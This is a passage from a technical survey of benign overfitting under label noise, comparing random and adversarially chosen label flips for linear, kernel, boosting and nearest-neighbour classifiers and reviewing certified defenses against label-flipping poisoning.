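Flipping a label changes it by 2, so m flips among n labels give ‖ξ‖²/n = 4m/n, which is 0.4 for 10 flips out of 100. The lower bound for arbitrary errors does not carry over directly to flips, because it relies on an adversary who can change every label by a small amount. It is harder to imitate a signal by making large changes to a few labels.

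An adversary can still concentrate a large share of the noise along one direction. Suppose that one direction is much stronger than the others and that the adversary flips the ten labels out of 100 that most increase the weight on it. If the inputs are Gaussian along that direction, about 30% of ‖ξ‖² then lies along it, compared with an average of 1% for random flips. That 1% matches the 1/n share of the noise that each strong direction picks up in the formula of Bartlett and colleagues. Choosing the flips therefore matters most when a few directions are strong.

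A bound on squared error is also a poor guide to the number of wrong predictions. If the true label is +1 or −1, a score with the wrong sign differs from it by at least 1, so the share of wrong predictions cannot exceed the average squared error measured against the true labels. The share can be much lower. In the standard example with clean labels, the squared error was about 0.60, but only 0.4% of predictions were wrong.

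Minimising a squared loss also doesn't guarantee few wrong predictions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) studies a weighted version of the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x))². Its minimiser classifies separable data perfectly when there is no label noise, but however rare random flips are, there are datasets for which it gets half of the points wrong. A few large errors can add more to a squared loss than many small ones, although every wrong prediction counts equally towards the error rate.

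### How dimension narrows the gap

In the two-cluster model with equal variances, there is little room for an adversary to exploit strong directions. A set of flips changes the minimum-norm weights by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ξ, and the squared length of this vector is at most

4m/λmin,

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix XXᵀ. Chinot and Lerasle start their proof from the same inequality. If the inputs are pure noise, λmin is close to (√p − √n)² in large samples. Random flips give an average squared change of 4m/(p − n − 1). For n = 100, the two compare as follows.

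| Dimensions p | (√p − √n)² | Upper limit on squared change, 10 flips | Average for 10 random flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 0.0049 | 0.0040 | 1.2 |

The ratio is about (√p + √n)/(√p − √n), which approaches 1 as p/n grows. In 200 dimensions, some combinations of the inputs nearly cancel out, and fitting a pattern of errors that matches such a combination takes a large change in the weights. In 10,000 dimensions, the inputs are so close to orthogonal that fitting any pattern takes a change of about the same size.

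The upper limit assumes that the errors match the worst combination exactly. Ten flips cannot match it, because it usually involves all 100 examples. By a rough calculation for 200 dimensions, an adversary who targets the worst combination causes a squared change a little more than twice the average for random flips. An adversary who targets several bad combinations at once might come closer to the limit.

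A flip reduces the signal more if the input lies far along its own class mean, so an obvious attack in the standard example is to flip the ten examples that lie farthest along theirs. Their dot product with μ, measured in the direction of their true class, averages about 39, compared with 30 for a typical example. This attack raises the clean-label error to about 3.5%, as much as 13 random flips would.

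Other attacks could also use the overlaps between the noise of different examples. We can put an upper bound on the damage they could do by combining the largest loss of signal that any ten flips can cause with the greatest length w can have under any labelling, √(n/λmin).

| Ten flips in the standard example | Clean-label error |
|---|---|
| Examples beyond a plane at 76 degrees | 2.1% |
| Random examples | 2.3% |
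| Examples farthest along their own class mean | 3.5% |
| Ceiling for any choice | About 6% |

These are leading-order figures for a typical training set, and no theorem guarantees them. The ceiling corresponds to about 17 random flips and is probably too high, because the flips that remove the most signal are generally not the ones that lengthen w the most. An adversary who sees the whole sample can therefore make the average error somewhat worse but cannot ruin the classifier with ten flips. Reversing the prediction for one particular input may be much easier.

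The same calculation shows that the bound for arbitrary errors is loose here. The mean squared change in a new example's score is about 0.006 for ten random flips and at most 0.01 for any ten flips, while the corresponding value of ‖ξ‖²/n is 0.4. When all the directions are equally weak, even errors chosen by an adversary have little effect on new scores, but the classifier also recovers only part of the signal, which makes the second term of the bound large.

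### AdaBoost and the sum of absolute weights

The near-equality of random and chosen flips in high dimensions depends on measuring w by its ordinary length. Some training methods tend to minimise other measures of w. AdaBoost, for example, combines many simple classifiers, each of which here uses one coordinate. At each step, it gives more weight to examples that the current combination fits badly, picks the coordinate that agrees best with the weighted labels, and slightly adjusts that coordinate's weight. With small enough steps, it approaches the maximum ℓ1-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of absolute weights among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the side of its label. This classifier tends to rely on few coordinates.

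Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues (2021), in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing*, studied this classifier when an adversary who knows all the inputs flips m labels. The true label is the sign of β·x, where β has length 1 and its absolute weights add up to at most √s. A β with s non-zero coordinates satisfies this condition. For Gaussian inputs and p at least of order n, the clean-label error is at most of the order of

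((s + m)(log p)^κ/n)^(1/3),

where κ is a constant. Because of the cube root, flips have to become eight times rarer to halve the bound when they are the main source of error. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the bound is already 10%, before the logarithm and the unspecified constant.

The proof first constructs a vector that fits all the recorded labels and has a fairly small sum of absolute weights. It does this by adding a correction to β that reverses the scores of the mislabelled examples and enlarges scores close to zero. The maximum ℓ1-margin classifier must therefore have a small sum too. The proof then shows that any vector with a similarly small sum that agrees with β on almost all the training inputs must also agree with it on almost all new inputs. An interpolating classifier disagrees with β on exactly m training inputs, whoever chose them, so the bound holds for every choice.

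The bound tends to zero only if the share of wrong labels does. This is unavoidable by the argument about the two planes, because these inputs have no gap between the classes. But that argument gives a minimum error of only m/n, much less than the cube root, and Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues leave open whether their exponent is the best possible. Their simulations used five relevant coordinates and ten times as many dimensions as examples. They chose the flipped labels at random, so the results don't help settle the question for adversaries.

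If a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random, the error does tend to zero, though extremely slowly. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers*, proved that for Gaussian inputs and a sparse β, the clean-label error is close to

√(κ′/log(p/n)),

where κ′ depends only on the noise. They have matching upper and lower bounds. To halve the error, one has to raise p/n to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. An adversary who flips the same share of labels can keep the error at η or above, so in this setting the difference between random and chosen flips never disappears.

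Stojanovic and colleagues also explain that the earlier proof cannot show this difference because it uses only the share of training inputs on which the classifier disagrees with β, which is the same for random and chosen flips. A sharper bound has to use the fact that random flips are unrelated to the rest of the input. They also show that with clean labels the error is of the order of (s/n)^(1/3) up to logarithms, even when β has only s non-zero coordinates, so the earlier bound cannot be improved much in that case.

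Whether overfitting is harmless under this measure also depends on the distribution of the inputs. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) construct a regression problem in which every coordinate takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, and the noise is independent of the inputs and has variance σ². With probability at least 1/5, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights has an excess squared error of at least σ²(log n)/9, which grows with the number of training examples, n. The problem has so many coordinates that every possible pattern of signs across the training examples occurs, so the solution minimises the largest error instead of the average squared error. The largest error is very sensitive to extreme noise. With Gaussian inputs of the same variances, the noise would be harmless.

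The construction needs more than 2n·2ⁿ dimensions, or over 10³² for 100 examples, so it is mainly a warning against extending Gaussian results to other data. Barzilai and Shamir also prove, without requiring Gaussian inputs, that random noise can be harmless for a family of other measures, including the largest absolute weight, which Adam minimises in some settings. Their theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, so it does not cover an adversary who looks at the inputs.

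### Interpolation compared with regularisation

Penalising the size of the weights does not improve the order of the worst-case error against an adversary, even though the classifier then need not fit every wrong label. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer prove that regularised regression has the same ‖ξ‖²/n term as interpolation if the penalty is small enough. Since their lower bound applies to every method, a better choice of penalty could improve only the constant. They see an advantage for interpolation here because it requires no tuning.

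With random noise and a sparse target, regularisation is clearly better. If only s of the p true weights are nonzero, a well-tuned penalty on the sum of absolute weights gives a squared error of order σ²s log(p/s)/n. For s = 5, p = 10,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.04σ², ignoring constants. Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer give an error of order σ² for the interpolating solution. The lower bound they cite is smaller by a factor of log(p/n), and they conjectured that this factor was unnecessary. But later work on Gaussian inputs, which Barzilai and Shamir summarise, found that the error is of order σ²/log(p/n). In the example, that is 0.43σ², about ten times the error with regularisation.

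A similar gap exists in classification. Stojanovic and colleagues report that, under random flips, regularised classifiers achieve an error of order s(log p)/√n for sparse targets, which falls much faster with n than 1/√log(p/n). Regularisation works well here because random errors average out over many examples, and a method that fits every label cannot benefit fully from this averaging.

The comparison between AdaBoost and regularised methods is less one-sided when an adversary chooses the flips. Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues find that their bound for AdaBoost is better than the one for an earlier regularised method if (m/n)⁴ is much smaller than s/n, and worse otherwise. If β has exactly s non-zero coordinates, another regularised method has a better bound than AdaBoost. These are comparisons of upper bounds, so they do not prove which method has the lower error on a given dataset.

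In the two-cluster example, regularisation lowers the error but leaves the adversary's relative advantage almost unchanged. Flipping the labels of the ten examples farthest along their own class mean, instead of ten random ones, raises the averaging classifier's error from 1.4% to about 2.0%. The increase is roughly half, as it is for the minimum-norm classifier.

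## Settings where fitting wrong labels raises the test error

In the standard example, a new input is about equally far from all 100 training inputs, at a distance of roughly 141, so no single label has much effect on its prediction. This is no longer true if the training set grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Some training inputs then lie very close to the new one instead of nearly at right angles to it, and a smooth function that fits a wrong label at one of them gives the new input almost the same score.

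### The one-nearest-neighbour rule

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the recorded label of the closest training input. It fits the training data exactly as long as no two training inputs coincide. Each training input has a cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other training input, and flipping its label reverses the predictions in that cell and nowhere else. If the whole cell belongs to one class, a wrong label raises the test error by exactly the cell's mass, the probability that a new example falls inside it. The n masses add up to 1, so their average is 1/n, and flipping m labels at random raises the test error by about m/n, or η.

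If the rule has an error of e with clean labels, random flips at rate η raise the clean-label error to

η + e(1 − 2η).

When e is zero, the error on test labels with the same noise is 2η(1 − η), which is 18% at a flip rate η of 10%. Cover and Hart derived this limit in 1967.

An adversary who sees the sample flips the labels of the inputs with the largest cells. Suppose that 100 inputs are drawn uniformly at random along a line. Each input's cell reaches halfway to its neighbour on either side, and the ten largest cells together contain about 25% of the probability mass. Flipping those ten labels raises the test error by about 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for ten random flips.

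High dimension alone does not help this rule, because it still copies a single label. In the standard example, two inputs from the same class are barely closer together than two from different classes. By a rough calculation, the rule gets 22% of new examples wrong with clean labels and 28% when ten of the 100 training labels are flipped at random. The minimum-norm classifier, which combines all 100 labels, gets 0.43% wrong with clean labels and 2.3% with the flipped ones.

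### Three classes of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training methods by the limit of their expected error as the number of training examples, n, grows with the data distribution fixed. Let R* be the lowest possible error, measured on labels with the same noise as the training labels, and let K be the number of classes, all equally common.

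| Overfitting | Limit of the squared error in regression | Limit of the error rate in classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | R* | R* | Averaging with weights that become infinite at distance zero |
| Tempered | Above R* but finite | Between R* and 1 − 1/K | One nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing | Minimum-norm regression with p = n |

With two classes and random flips, the clean-label error tends to zero, to something between zero and one half, or to one half.

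The theorems for the two-cluster model let p grow faster than n, whereas this classification keeps p fixed. This matters because, if p stays at 10,000 while the training set keeps growing, a linear classifier passes through the double-descent peak near n = 10,000, and well beyond that peak, usually no linear classifier can fit randomly flipped labels. A method that interpolates at every n therefore has to be more flexible than a linear classifier.

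Mallinar and colleagues show that kernel regression, one such method, can fall into any of the three classes. A kernel's eigenvalues correspond to the variances λᵢ in linear regression. If λᵢ = 1/i^α with α > 1 and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the squared error of the minimum-norm solution tends to ασ². The best possible value is σ², so overfitting is tempered, with an excess of (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/b), in p dimensions, α is 1 + 1/p and the excess is σ²/p, which is a tenth of the noise variance when p = 10. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/b²), fall faster than any power of i, and its error grows without limit. As in linear regression, overfitting is benign only if the eigenvalues fall extremely slowly, and Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel whose eigenvalues do this in a fixed number of dimensions.

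Mallinar and colleagues start their derivation from error formulas that physicists obtained by non-rigorous methods, and they treat the kernel's components as if they were Gaussian. Simulations with power-law eigenvalues and 1,024 examples gave errors close to ασ², but the simulations also used Gaussian components. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption needs checking for each kernel.

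Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with randomly flipped labels. As the training set grew, the test error of the interpolating networks approached a roughly linear function of the flip rate with a slope of about one, the same as for one nearest neighbour. Fitting flipped labels also raised the test error of a small network, even when the true label was the same for every input and the inputs lay on a sphere in ten dimensions. When they stopped training before the networks had fitted the flipped labels, the error came close to zero with the larger training sets.

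### Smooth functions in a fixed number of dimensions

Even if training picks the smoothest function that fits the data, wrong labels can still raise the test error when the number of dimensions is fixed. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and all its derivatives up to order k. Each size is the q-th root of the integral of the absolute value to the power q. Their theorem covers every function that fits all the labels and has a norm at most γ times the smallest possible for a function that fits them.

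The inputs must fill a bounded region with a density that is neither zero nor unlimited anywhere. At every input, the recorded label must have at least a fixed probability of being worse than the best prediction by a fixed amount. The distribution of labels must change continuously with the input, extreme labels must be rare, and the best prediction must have a finite norm. The loss may be any common regression loss. The value of k must lie between p/q and 1.5p/q. Below that range, a function could fit each label with an extremely narrow spike that barely increases its norm.

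Under these assumptions, and for large enough n, the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least

Cγ^(−pq/(kq − p))

with high probability, where C does not depend on n. For k = 2 and q = 2 in three dimensions, the exponent is −6, so the guaranteed damage is 64 times smaller for functions with twice the smallest norm. This case corresponds to the Laplace kernel, for which the formula of Mallinar and colleagues gives an excess squared error of σ²/3.

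The proof resembles the calculation for one nearest neighbour. It first bounds the smallest norm by building a function with a separate bump at each training input. It then finds a large set of inputs that have bad labels and are not too close to any other input. A function with a limited norm cannot change quickly, so after fitting a bad label it stays wrong in a ball around that input, with a radius of order n^(−1/p). Each ball has a probability mass of about 1/n, and the number of balls is proportional to n, so their total mass does not shrink as n grows.

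Karhadkar and colleagues prove this for regression losses and not for the error rate. Near a label of −1 that should be +1, however, a smooth interpolating function has to be negative, so the same argument suggests that wrong predictions also persist if the classes are separated by a gap. (Without a gap, the best prediction jumps at the boundary and violates their assumptions.)

### Local rules that fit every label and still converge

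Interpolation in a fixed number of dimensions can be benign if the function can have spikes. According to Mallinar and colleagues, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) gave nearest-neighbour rules that fit every training label and still approach the best possible error. Such a rule takes a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest training inputs, and a label's weight goes to infinity as the distance to its input goes to zero. The prediction at a training input is therefore that input's own label, while predictions elsewhere average many labels.

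In three dimensions, with k = 100 and weights of 1/distance, the average weight is 1.5/R if the 100 neighbours fill a ball of radius R evenly. An isolated wrong label decides the prediction only where its weight exceeds the sum of the other 99, which means within about R/150 of its input. Under the one-nearest-neighbour rule, it would decide the prediction wherever its input is the nearest neighbour. That region is typically about 34,000 times larger, so the wrong label does about 1/34,000 as much damage with k = 100. The damage disappears as k grows, if k grows more slowly than n so that the neighbours stay close.

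The same three authors also studied simplicial interpolation, which divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) with training inputs at the corners and interpolates linearly between the p + 1 corner labels. If one corner has a wrong label, the prediction is wrong in the part of the simplex where that corner has more than half of the weight. This part is a half-scale copy of the simplex, with 2⁻ᵖ of its volume. The simplices that share a training input have a total probability mass of (p + 1)/n on average, so one isolated flip adds an average of (p + 1)2⁻ᵖ/n to the test error. In one dimension that is 1/n, the same as for one nearest neighbour, but in ten dimensions it is about 93 times less. For a fixed p, this advantage over one nearest neighbour does not grow with more data, so the overfitting is tempered.

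Averaging protects only against random flips. An adversary can flip just over half of the labels in a region with a probability mass of almost 2η, and the weighted vote will then be wrong nearly everywhere in that region. The same flips would add only about η to the test error of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

### Boosting when no classifier can fit the flips

Random flips can do much worse damage to a linear classifier that has too few dimensions to fit them. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, study AdaBoost and other boosting methods that lower a convex loss. For any such method and any positive rate of random flips, they construct a dataset that the method learns well from clean labels but with at most 50% accuracy from noisy ones. Stopping early or limiting the sum of absolute weights does not help. *The perils of being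 unhinged* (2021) explains that the result covers differentiable convex losses that never rise as the score improves, including the exponential and logistic losses.

The construction uses only three distinct inputs in two dimensions, all of true class +1. For a small γ, a quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, 5γ) and half at (γ, −γ). The weight vector (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly, and training with the logistic loss on clean labels converges to its direction.

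With γ = 0.02 and 10% of the labels flipped at random, minimising the logistic loss gives weights w ≈ (2.45, 9.27), and the scores of the three inputs are 2.45, 0.98 and −0.14. The last score has the wrong sign, so the classifier misclassifies half of the examples.

The flipped labels at (1, 0) cause this by limiting the first weight. The right and wrong labels there balance at a finite score, as in the earlier example with a single coordinate. For the logistic loss, this score is log 9, or about 2.2. With the first weight near this value, the other two inputs have scores close to zero. Training can then still lower the loss by raising the second weight, even though there are twice as many examples at (γ, −γ) as at (γ, 5γ), because this raises the score at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the score at (γ, −γ).

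The example violates the requirement that p be much larger than n. Each input occurs many times with both labels, so no classifier can interpolate the data. A wrong label at (1, 0) has almost 12 times the influence of a correct one, an imbalance that the loss-ratio lemma rules out in high dimensions. The example therefore shows the harm from wrong labels that a linear classifier cannot fit, and does not contradict the theorems on interpolation.

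Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from using linear classifiers, not from the loss or the algorithm. The three-point example is consistent with this, because a model that could choose each input's score separately would set all three scores to log 9 and classify every input correctly, even with the same convex loss and noisy labels.

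### A dimension only a few times the number of examples

Between these low-dimensional cases and the theorems with p far above n lies what Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, call mild overparameterisation, where p/n is a constant above 1. They study the two-cluster model with Gaussian noise, random flips at a fixed rate and a signal strength of at least a constant times √log n. With clean labels, the error of the maximum-margin classifier falls towards zero like a power of 1/n. With noisy labels, its clean-label error is at least the smaller of Φ(−2), which is 2.3%, and

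(m/(cp)) exp(−cp/m)

for some constant c. Since p/m stays constant as n grows, so does this lower bound, however strong the signal is.

A short geometric argument explains why. Reflect the mislabelled examples of class −1 through the origin, so that all m mislabelled inputs are scattered around μ. A classifier that fits their wrong labels gives each of them a negative score, and therefore their average too. This average is only about √(p/m) away from μ. If μ itself has a positive score, the boundary has to pass between the two points, and so

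w·μ/‖w‖ ≤ √(p/m).

Wen and colleagues apply the same idea to the mislabelled examples of one class. The argument does not depend on the margin, so it applies to every linear classifier that fits the wrong labels.

The bound shows that the error does not vanish, but it gives little information about the error's size. For n = 100, p = 200 and ten flipped labels, the bound allows an error as low as four in a million, whereas the calculated error of the minimum-norm classifier is about 12% when ‖μ‖² = 30.

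Stopping training early avoids the problem. Wen and colleagues prove that a single pass through the data with small steps, starting from zero, gives an error that tends to zero. Such small steps barely change the losses, so every example has about the same influence and the result is close to the averaging classifier. In the example with 200 dimensions, the averaging classifier makes about one error in ten million, even with the same ten wrong labels.

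They arrived at this theory after getting different results on two image datasets. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) until it fit the training data exactly, and its loss on validation images did not get worse. They also trained the larger ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. Its validation loss reached a minimum partway through training and then rose. Networks of this kind have around ten million parameters, roughly 200 per training image for CIFAR-10 but only about ten for ImageNet. ImageNet is also known to contain wrong and ambiguous labels.

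This comparison is weak evidence for the theory because the two experiments also differ in the network, the number of classes and the training schedule. Validation loss can also rise without more wrong predictions, because it increases when a network becomes more confident in the mistakes it already makes.

The control experiments are more informative because they use accuracy and change one thing at a time:

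- **Label noise.** Wen and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet18 on each version. Validation accuracy first rose and then fell sharply as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the fall was steeper with more noise.
- **Width.** They kept the noise at 20% and made a similar network up to four times as wide, with four runs per width. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the accuracy at the end of training rose with the width.

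Both results agree with the theory, in which more parameters reduce the harm from fitting wrong labels. They do not show how many parameters per example are enough, and Wen and colleagues note that it is unclear how the number of parameters in a linear model relates to the number in a network. In their conclusion, they also mention using self-training to test the hypothesis on ImageNet itself, but they report no results.

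### Storing a wrong label without acting on it

All interpolating classifiers memorise the wrong labels, so memorisation cannot explain why only some of them predict well. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, distinguishes storage from expressed information. Storage is the information the trained model contains about the training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. Expressed information, V(x), is the entropy of the prediction at a new input x across repeated training runs on fresh samples. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction, and one bit if two predictions are equally likely.

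The claim about storage is correct, because running an interpolating model on the training inputs recovers every training label. The model therefore contains all the randomness in the labels. For 100 examples with 10% random flips, that is about 47 bits with any interpolating method.

The formula that links expressed information to the error is also correct, but for two classes it does little more than express the error probability on a different scale. If the most frequent prediction at x is right, the probability of an error at x is the probability of any other prediction, and V(x) is the entropy of that probability. The framework can therefore be used to measure whether wrong labels affect new predictions, but explaining why they do still requires arguments like those about cells or near-orthogonality.

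Nikolaou illustrates the difference with 4,096 examples that have one informative feature and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The flip rate is 20% for half of the informative feature's values and 10% for the others. All the methods below fit nearly every label, and each stores about 2,440 bits of label noise.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the best possible, on noisy labels |
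|---|---|---|
| Look-up table plus majority vote | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

The look-up table returns the recorded label for any input it has seen. For other inputs, it returns the majority label among examples with the same value of the informative feature. New inputs almost never match a training input, so the table almost never returns a memorised wrong label. The flipped labels raise the error of gradient boosting, which here adds up decision trees, but only moderately. In a separate run, its excess error was 1.1% after 15 rounds and 5.0% after 200.

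Nikolaou's definitions of catastrophic and tempered overfitting differ from those of Mallinar and colleagues, although he presents his framework as a reading of their three classes. He calls overfitting catastrophic if the most frequent prediction remains wrong for some share of inputs. If that share is 1%, the error can stay far below one half, which Mallinar and colleagues would call tempered. His definition of tempered overfitting also includes predictions that amount to coin tosses, which they would call catastrophic.

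Expressed information may still be useful for choosing between interpolating models, because estimating it requires no correct labels. To estimate it, one trains each model on two separate halves of the data and counts how often the two versions disagree on new inputs. The halves must not overlap, since two versions that fitted the same wrong label will agree on it. Nikolaou tested this method on 15 datasets with three kinds of label noise. On average, the chosen model's error was 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's. The gap was 1.36 points with a single validation set with noisy labels, and 0.56 with five-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computation.

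But when the flip rate differed between classes, five-fold cross-validation did better (1.00 against 1.21 points), because a mistake that both halves share produces no disagreement. The extreme case is an adversary who commits in advance to reversing every label in one region. With enough data, every training set leads to the same wrong prediction at every point there, so the expressed information in that region is zero.

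## Checking single predictions and slightly altered inputs

In the standard example, no choice of ten label flips raises the average error much above 6%, but fewer than ten are usually enough to reverse the prediction for a particular input. For a minimum-norm classifier, the exact number needed is easy to calculate.

### Counting the flips that reverse a prediction

Since the weights are linear in the labels, so is the score at a new input x:

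w·x = c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ, where c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx.

The coefficients c depend only on the inputs. Label i contributes cᵢyᵢ to the score, so flipping it lowers the score by 2cᵢyᵢ, regardless of the other labels. If the score is positive, the best attack therefore flips labels in order of their contributions, largest first. The prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than half of the score. If the score is negative, the same procedure works with all signs reversed. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) applies this sorting method to several classifiers whose scores are linear in the labels.

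The two-point example shows how unequal the contributions can be. With inputs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), both labelled +1, the new input (1, 1, 0) has a score of 2/3. The first label contributes 7/12 and the second 1/12. Flipping only the first label changes the score to −1/2, while flipping only the second lowers it to +1/2.

In the standard example, a typical new input has a score of 0.23 towards its true class. The 100 contributions average 0.0023, but their standard deviation is about 0.01, because the dot product of two unrelated inputs is around 100 in size and the inverse Gram matrix divides it by about 10,000. Many contributions are therefore negative, and the largest are more than ten times the average. The six largest are typically about 0.027, 0.024, 0.022, 0.020, 0.019 and 0.018. The first five add up to 0.112, just short of half the score (0.115), and the sixth brings the total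 to 0.13. Flipping those six labels therefore reverses the prediction. Some inputs with the same score need only five flips, and others need seven.

Random flips are much less effective. On average, m random flips multiply the score by 1 − 2m/n, which reaches zero only when half of the labels are wrong. Fewer flips can reverse a prediction by chance, but the probability is below one in 10,000 for six flips and only about 16% for 30.

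Changing the prediction for a new input takes fewer label flips when its score is smaller. The table compares random flips with flips that an adversary chooses separately for each new input.

| Labels flipped out of 100 | Error with random flips | Error with flips chosen for each new example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 1 | 0.52% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 98% |

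The adversary can reverse almost any single prediction by flipping ten training labels, but cannot reverse many predictions at once, because the labels that contribute most to the prediction at one input are a nearly random selection at another.

These are again leading-order figures for the minimum-norm classifier. They also apply to the maximum-margin classifier as long as every example remains a support vector. By a rough calculation with Hsu and colleagues' test, this condition holds in a typical training set after up to ten flips, whichever labels are flipped.

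### Damage to near-copies of a mislabelled example

Flipping label i moves the score at x by about 2(x·xᵢ)/p. For an unrelated input, the shift is around 0.02 in either direction, which rarely matters. For xᵢ itself, it is about 2, enough to move the score from 1 to −1. For inputs that resemble xᵢ, the shift is between these two sizes.

Suppose that a new input belongs to the same class as the mislabelled example and that its noise has a correlation of ρ with the noise of xᵢ. In the direction of the true class, the score of xᵢ is −1, made up of +0.226 from the signal and −1.226 from its noise. The new input inherits a share ρ of that noise contribution, and its average score is

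0.226 − 1.226ρ.

The average falls to zero at ρ = 0.18, where the prediction is as likely to be wrong as right. At ρ = 0.4, the classifier gets more than 99.9% of such inputs wrong. Inputs at these two values of ρ are about 128 and 110 away from the mislabelled example, respectively, while unrelated inputs are 141 away. The mislabelled example can therefore cause errors on inputs that are not very close to it.

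New examples drawn independently from the two clusters almost never come this close to xᵢ. Their correlations with xᵢ have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a correlation of 0.18 is 18 standard deviations from the mean. An error rate measured on independent examples therefore does not reflect this damage. The damage matters when inputs recur in slightly different form. For example, if a patient's X-ray was mislabelled in the training data, the classifier is likely to repeat the mistake on a second X-ray of the same patient.

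### Certificates from random relabelling

A certificate guarantees that no change to at most k of the training labels would have altered a given prediction. So if at most k of the recorded labels are wrong, training on the correct labels would have led to the same prediction. That prediction may still be incorrect, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples whose predictions are both correct and certified for at least k label changes.

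Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates from a majority vote. In principle, one trains a classifier many times, each time after reversing every recorded label independently with probability q, and predicts the class that wins most often. If two lists of labels differ in only a few places, the random reversals make them hard to tell apart, so a clear majority under one list must remain a majority under the other. Let v be the majority's share of the vote. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of altered labels is at most

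log(1/(4v(1 − v)))/(2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

A least-squares classifier's score is a weighted sum of the labels, so a standard tail bound limits v without repeated training. The certificate requires extra computation that grows linearly with the number of training examples.

The formula underestimates how many flips a prediction can withstand. In the standard example with q = 0.1, the predicted class gets 99.87% of the vote for the typical new input, which certifies one flip. As q approaches zero, the formula's limit approaches half the number of flips needed to reverse the prediction. For an input that needs six, it therefore certifies two, although sorting the contributions shows that the prediction withstands five. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which takes more computation to prepare and certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

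On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 label flips with q = 0.12. They used features from a network trained without labels, since wrong labels could also corrupt the features. On a set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, they reversed more than 99% of an ordinary classifier's test predictions, using at most 23 label flips for each. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips.

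Random relabelling probably explains little of that improvement. The dog-and-fish result used q = 0.0001, at which about 84% of the training runs would have no reversed labels, so the majority vote always matches the prediction from the recorded labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore in effect certified a regularised least-squares classifier, while the one they attacked used logistic regression. The sorting method would apply to the same least-squares classifier and would certify at least as many flips. Making a classifier robust can also reduce its accuracy. When telling handwritten ones from sevens, their classifier got 94.5% right without any attack, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one.

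### Certificates from separate training sets

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A wrong label affects only one classifier. If the winning class leads by g votes, overturning the result takes at least g/2 flipped labels, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The method must assign examples to parts without using their labels, or a flip could also move an example from one part to another.

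The guarantee works for any type of classifier, including deep networks, but it requires training one classifier per part. With k parts, it covers at most about k/2 flips. On CIFAR-10, *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports certificates against more than 300 flips for at least half of the test images, compared with 175 for random relabelling. The method also covers inserted or deleted examples, but only up to nine of them for half of the CIFAR-10 images.

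In the standard example, the extreme version of this is to train a separate classifier on each of the 100 examples. Each is right about 62% of the time, so a typical vote is 62 to 38, and it takes 12 flips to produce a tie, twice as many as it takes to reverse the minimum-norm prediction. The vote is more robust because every example counts equally, however large its dot product with the new input. However, the clean-label error is about 1.3% instead of 0.43%. The combined classifier also no longer interpolates, because the classifier trained on a mislabelled example votes for its wrong label but is usually outvoted by the rest.

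*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in more than one part. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, as long as the individual classifiers need as little data as possible to learn.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

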